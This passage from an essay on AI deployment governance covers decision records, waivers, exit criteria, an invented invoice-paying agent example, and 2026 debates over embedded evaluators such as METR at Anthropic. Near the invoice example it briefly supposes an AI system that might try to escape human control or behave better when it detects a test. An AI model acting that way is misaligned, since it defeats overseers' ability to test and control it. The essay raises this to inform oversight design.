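A full record would also state what happens if the results are inconclusive. Thiokol's engineers and some of the people who worked on Starliner felt they had to prove the spacecraft unsafe. To prevent this, a team can agree on one sentence, before anyone has a stake in the results, saying that the pilot stays small until the evidence meets the criteria.

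Anthropic reasonably argued against fixing tests in advance because the best tests change and old ones can miss new dangers. A team can handle this by allowing amendments, as long as it dates each one, gives the reason and keeps the original. Readers can then see whether the team changed the test before or after it knew the result. If possible, the team should run both the old test and the new one.

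All this takes time. Raji and colleagues admit that auditing is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", while AI teams work fast, and they suggest a lighter version for products that need less scrutiny. Medical regulators similarly ask far less of a tongue depressor than of a deep brain implant. For an agent that sorts a team's email, the plan might be half a page. For an agent that moves money, spending a day on the plan is better than arguing later about what the pilot was meant to show.

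### During the pilot

During the pilot, staff log every test, including informal ones. Most entries need only one line with the date, the tester, the model version and settings, what the tester tried, what happened and who was told. If the result worries the tester, the entry also names someone who must reply.

Microsoft could have known at once whether its trial in India used GPT-4 if the model version had been logged. Recording who was responsible for following up each worrying result would have obliged somebody at Marshall to pursue the first O-ring damage in flight.

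A full record needs more than test scores. Raji and colleagues advise auditors to interview the people building a system and to write down what the measurements miss. At OpenAI, for example, testers felt that a new version of GPT-4o was "slightly off", which the measurements did not show.

Some documents will be missing. Raji and colleagues found that documents are often scattered among teams, and suggest that auditors either write the missing ones themselves or require a team to do so. These later accounts help explain the product, but they are weaker evidence of what people knew when they made a decision, so each one should show the date it was actually written.

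Forms also invite box-ticking, as Ontario's surgical checklists may have done. Raji and colleagues suggest avoiding yes-or-no questions and asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk. An engineer can answer "Has the team considered safety?" without thinking, but has to know something about the tests to answer "Which result worried you most?". People can still copy last month's answer, so somebody outside the team needs to read a few entries and ask about them.

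### Exceptions

When a team wants to go ahead without meeting one of its own requirements, it needs a waiver with a reason, an owner, an expiry date and a list of the people who have been told. The 1983 O-ring waiver apparently had no expiry date, and the managers above Lawrence Mulloy apparently never heard about his waivers of the launch constraint.

The waiver should also state any assumption it depends on, along with a result that would disprove it. If the O-ring waiver had included such a result, Thiokol's cold tests could have triggered a review.

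For software, a limit on use can work better than an expiry date alone. An agent might handle a hundred tasks in its first month and a million in its second, so a 60-day waiver could cover far more risk than the approver imagined.

Expiry dates also keep the list short enough to read, because obsolete waivers lapse when nobody renews them, without the sort of two-year review NASA needed. Grouping waivers by problem shortens the list further by removing duplicates.

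### The scaling decision

At the end of the pilot, the decision-maker needs a short summary with a link from each claim to the full evidence. Few executives will read every test report, but one who doubts a claim should be able to check it. Officials at NASA Headquarters could not do this in February 1985, when the charts they saw left out Thiokol's suspicion that cold affected the O-rings.

Summaries can lose uncertainty even when they are technically accurate. In August 2026, Anthropic published a redacted Risk Report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its wording with the private version. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible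 we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

One safeguard is to let the people who disagree check the summary. Each objector could add a few signed sentences to it and get a written answer from the decision-maker. Under this rule, Thiokol's fax before the Challenger launch would have included Roger Boisjoly's own words.

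The decision-maker also needs a list of differences between the trial and the planned release, such as new kinds of users, extra permissions or less supervision. The extra putty in the Shuttle's ground-test motors would have belonged on such a list, and so would the change in users from vetted security teams to the general public when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

Signed objections create a legal risk for the company, because after an accident a victim's lawyer could show a jury the memo in which an engineer predicted it. Company lawyers may therefore encourage staff to raise concerns by phone, and engineers may soften what they write. Some AI developers and their critics oppose shielding companies from liability. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that obeying a federal AI law should not by itself protect a company from liability. Dario Amodei wrote in November that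 companies should be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed that liability should remain, though he criticized other parts of Amodei's essay.

Under that standard, a written warning hurts a company that ignored it but can help one that answered it well. Lawyers have to advise the company before they know how it will respond, so they may still think it safer to put less in writing. But a lack of written records can also cause legal trouble. In Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI had to defend its safety reviews against the recollections of former executives and directors.

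Companies can make it easier to write candidly by asking objectors for technical facts and the result that would change their minds, rather than asking whether a colleague was reckless. Employees also need protection from retaliation. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, found that a proposed US law already provided most of the protection needed. However, the law could leave out evaluators hired to test models and employees who report violations of state AI laws. Both groups would be likely to write or read a decision record.

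### After the release

After the release, each condition in the decision record needs an owner and a review date. If the date passes without a review, access should return to its earlier limits. After STS-112 shed foam, NASA let the deadline for an explanation slip and kept flying.

The record must also name the person who can close a problem, and that person should be outside the project. Software can keep the problem open until they sign, which would have prevented the mistaken closure of the O-ring problem before Challenger's launch.

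### An invented example: an agent that pays invoices

The company, people and numbers in this example are invented. A firm that pays invoices for small businesses wants an AI agent to take over work from its clerks. It defines a serious error as sending more than $500 to the wrong account. During the pilot, the agent prepares each payment and a clerk checks it before any money moves. The clerks log the agent's errors before correcting them. The firm expects to make a million payments a year after full release. Its exit criterion, set in advance, is 95 percent confidence that serious errors occur in no more than 0.1 percent of tasks.

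After four weeks, the agent has completed 1,200 tasks with no serious error. When a trial of *n* uses has no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Here the limit is 3/1,200, or 0.25 percent, which is equivalent to 2,500 serious errors per million tasks. The true rate may be much lower, but the pilot has not ruled out a rate this high.

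To meet the criterion, the firm would need about 3/0.001 = 3,000 clean tasks. At 300 tasks a week, the remaining 1,800 would take another six weeks. A single serious error would raise the total needed to about 4,750.

Waiting might not settle the matter, because even if the agent's true error rate were 0.05 percent, half the permitted level, it would have only about a 41 percent chance of completing 1,800 more tasks without an error. Managers can therefore have a defensible reason to go ahead early, as long as they don't pretend that the agent has met the criterion. They might write this decision record.

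| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Decision | March 1, 2027: open the agent to all customers for up to 10,000 payments, none above $2,000 |
| Requirement waived | No more than 0.1 percent serious errors, with 95 percent confidence (set on January 4) |
| Evidence | Model version 4.1: 1,200 clean pilot tasks, upper limit 0.25 percent. Informal test on February 9: two wrong account numbers in 40 blurred scans |
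| Differences from the pilot | Clerks will no longer check most payments first. Almost all pilot invoices were typed, but a fifth of all customers send scans |
| Reason | Six more weeks would delay 9,000 customers, and the payment cap limits losses |
| Alternatives rejected | Finish the 3,000 tasks first; open the agent to 600 customers |
| Objection | L. Marsh, test lead: "The pilot hardly tested scans. I would wait until it has." Signed |
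| Reply | J. Petersen, head of operations: "A clerk will check every scan before payment." Signed |
| Conditions | Clerks check a random 2,000 of the other payments within a day. Any serious error brings back the pilot rules |
| Owner and approver | J. Petersen |
| People told | Chief executive, audit committee, all customers |
| Expiry | After 10,000 payments, on April 12, or when the model version changes, whichever comes first |
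| Closure | Head of internal audit only |

This waiver limits the risk that Petersen is accepting. At the upper limit of 0.25 percent, 10,000 payments would include about 25 serious errors, costing at most $50,000 with a cap of $2,000 each. The clerks' 2,000 checks will also provide the missing evidence. If the clerks find no serious error, the agent will have 3,200 clean tasks and will meet the original criterion, at least for typed invoices.

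The record includes the informal test, even though it was too small and unusual to count toward the 1,200 tasks. The test lets Petersen see which invoices are dangerous and keep the clerks on those. Without it, Marsh's objection would look like general nervousness. Marsh still wanted to wait, and her objection stays in the record.

### After a model update

Two weeks later, the firm's AI supplier replaces version 4.1 with version 4.2. By then, the clerks have checked 800 of the random payments and found no serious error. That brings the old version to 2,000 tasks without a serious error, which puts the upper limit on its rate of serious errors at 0.15 percent. The new version hasn't completed any tasks. The waiver ends, and the firm has to decide again.

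Continuing the count from 2,000 would assume that the new version is at least as reliable as the old one on this job. Small changes to an AI system can have wide effects. Raji and colleagues cite a warning from machine-learning engineers, "Change Anything Change Everything", which applies because a model mixes so many sources of data that nobody can isolate one improvement. If the firm treats the new version as untested, the first 300 clean payments will put an upper limit of 1 percent on the rate of serious errors, or 10,000 in a million payments.

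The firm can recover some evidence quickly if it has kept the old invoices and records of the correct payments. It can run all 2,000 invoices through version 4.2 overnight without sending any money. A clean result would again give a limit of 0.15 percent for invoices like those. But the replay cannot show how the new version would handle an email from a supplier or a type of invoice that the old customers never sent. The result would also be misleading if engineers had used the same invoices to adjust the agent's instructions.

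The firm could decide in advance which changes need a replay and which need a new pilot, and record the choice each time. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions is less risky than switching to a new model, so restarting a full trial after every change would be wasteful. Such a rule, like the one NASA adopted for critical parts after Challenger, works only if each test entry identifies the exact system tested.

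Payments are an easy case because clerks can recognize and count errors. The rule of three also assumes that the tasks are independent, so it would fail if one hidden fault affected thousands of payments at once. Counting works even less well for an AI system that might try to escape human control, since one event could be catastrophic and the system might behave better when it detects a test. For that risk, decision-makers can still record what they believed and why, but they cannot reduce the evidence to an error rate.

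### Who gets to read it?

Publishing the whole record would often be unwise. A detailed test of a model's hacking ability could help attackers, and training methods are valuable to competitors. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not share everything relevant to its safety work, so it would give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions.

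Amodei first proposed embedded evaluators for the whole industry in September. In a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he wrote that evaluators inside each company would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In his November essay, embedded evaluators were one of five elements he wanted in a federal law. The other four were risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace of development overall.

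To trace decisions, evaluators most need access to the decisions as well as the models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators will be able to "follow the decisions that govern how those models are built and deployed" and talk directly to employees. They could compare a signed objection with the summary that reached the chief executive. Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund the evaluators.

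METR's terms of access to Anthropic are the clearest published. Сизов (2026) writes in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to remove information in narrow categories, including customer data, model architecture and confidential communications with lawyers. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

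Under the exception for lawyers, if a company sent safety objections through its legal department, evaluators might read them but have to keep them out of their reports. The company could avoid this by keeping the technical objections and replies in the decision record and putting only requests for legal advice in the protected file.

METR's first results show the value and limits of the arrangement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models from mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But after reading the private report and other internal data, METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not make that judgment using the same evidence.

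On the same day, November 5, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

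An earlier METR review had weaker formal protection. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their work but did neither. However, they worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they had less secret material to reveal. Deeper access may therefore give evaluators better evidence for their conclusions but leave the public less able to check them.

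A company can prove that it hasn't changed its exit criteria without making them public. On the day it sets the criteria, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. An evaluator could later use the code to confirm that the criteria in the private record were the original ones. Someone would still have to read the record, because the fingerprint would not show whether the criteria were sensible or the record was complete.

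### Can evaluators do more than read?

Critics of embedded evaluators mostly object that the evaluators would have too little power. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, describes the objections of Julie Andersen Hill, a scholar of bank regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school. Bank examiners can limit a bank's growth, order it to stop an activity, force out its managers and, in extreme cases, close it. The evaluators Amodei proposed could investigate and report but could not stop a company from training or releasing a model. Hill thought they would look much like an internal compliance department if the company also chose them, controlled what they saw and could ignore their findings.

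Gyges doubts that METR can be a meaningful check even as a reader, arguing that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some AI lab staff. He suggests that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks more broadly whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down.

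These three criticisms date from September, before Amodei proposed requiring evaluators by law. A legal requirement would answer part of Gyges's complaint, because a company could no longer send evaluators away whenever it liked. It would not by itself make them independent or let them stop a release. It is also not close to passing. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

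The power to call a stop also has limits. Hill acknowledges that bank examiners have failed to prevent major collapses and that critics have accused them of being too close to the banks. Constant supervision is expensive too, and large companies can afford it more easily than small ones.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) supports outside evaluation but thinks it is too early to talk of verifying safety claims, because companies do not make structured, standard claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Exit criteria would help with the first problem, since an evaluator can check whether 3,000 tasks were clean, but they would not provide a way to measure that risk.

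Evaluators can improve the record without the power to stop a release. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW has tested unreleased models for several developers, told CNBC that his team has no veto. But it can document a risk that the developer missed and force the company to make an informed decision. A law could also give evaluators the right to a written answer from the decision-maker before a release. The company could still go ahead, but if the model then caused harm, investigators would have the warning, the answer and the dates of both.
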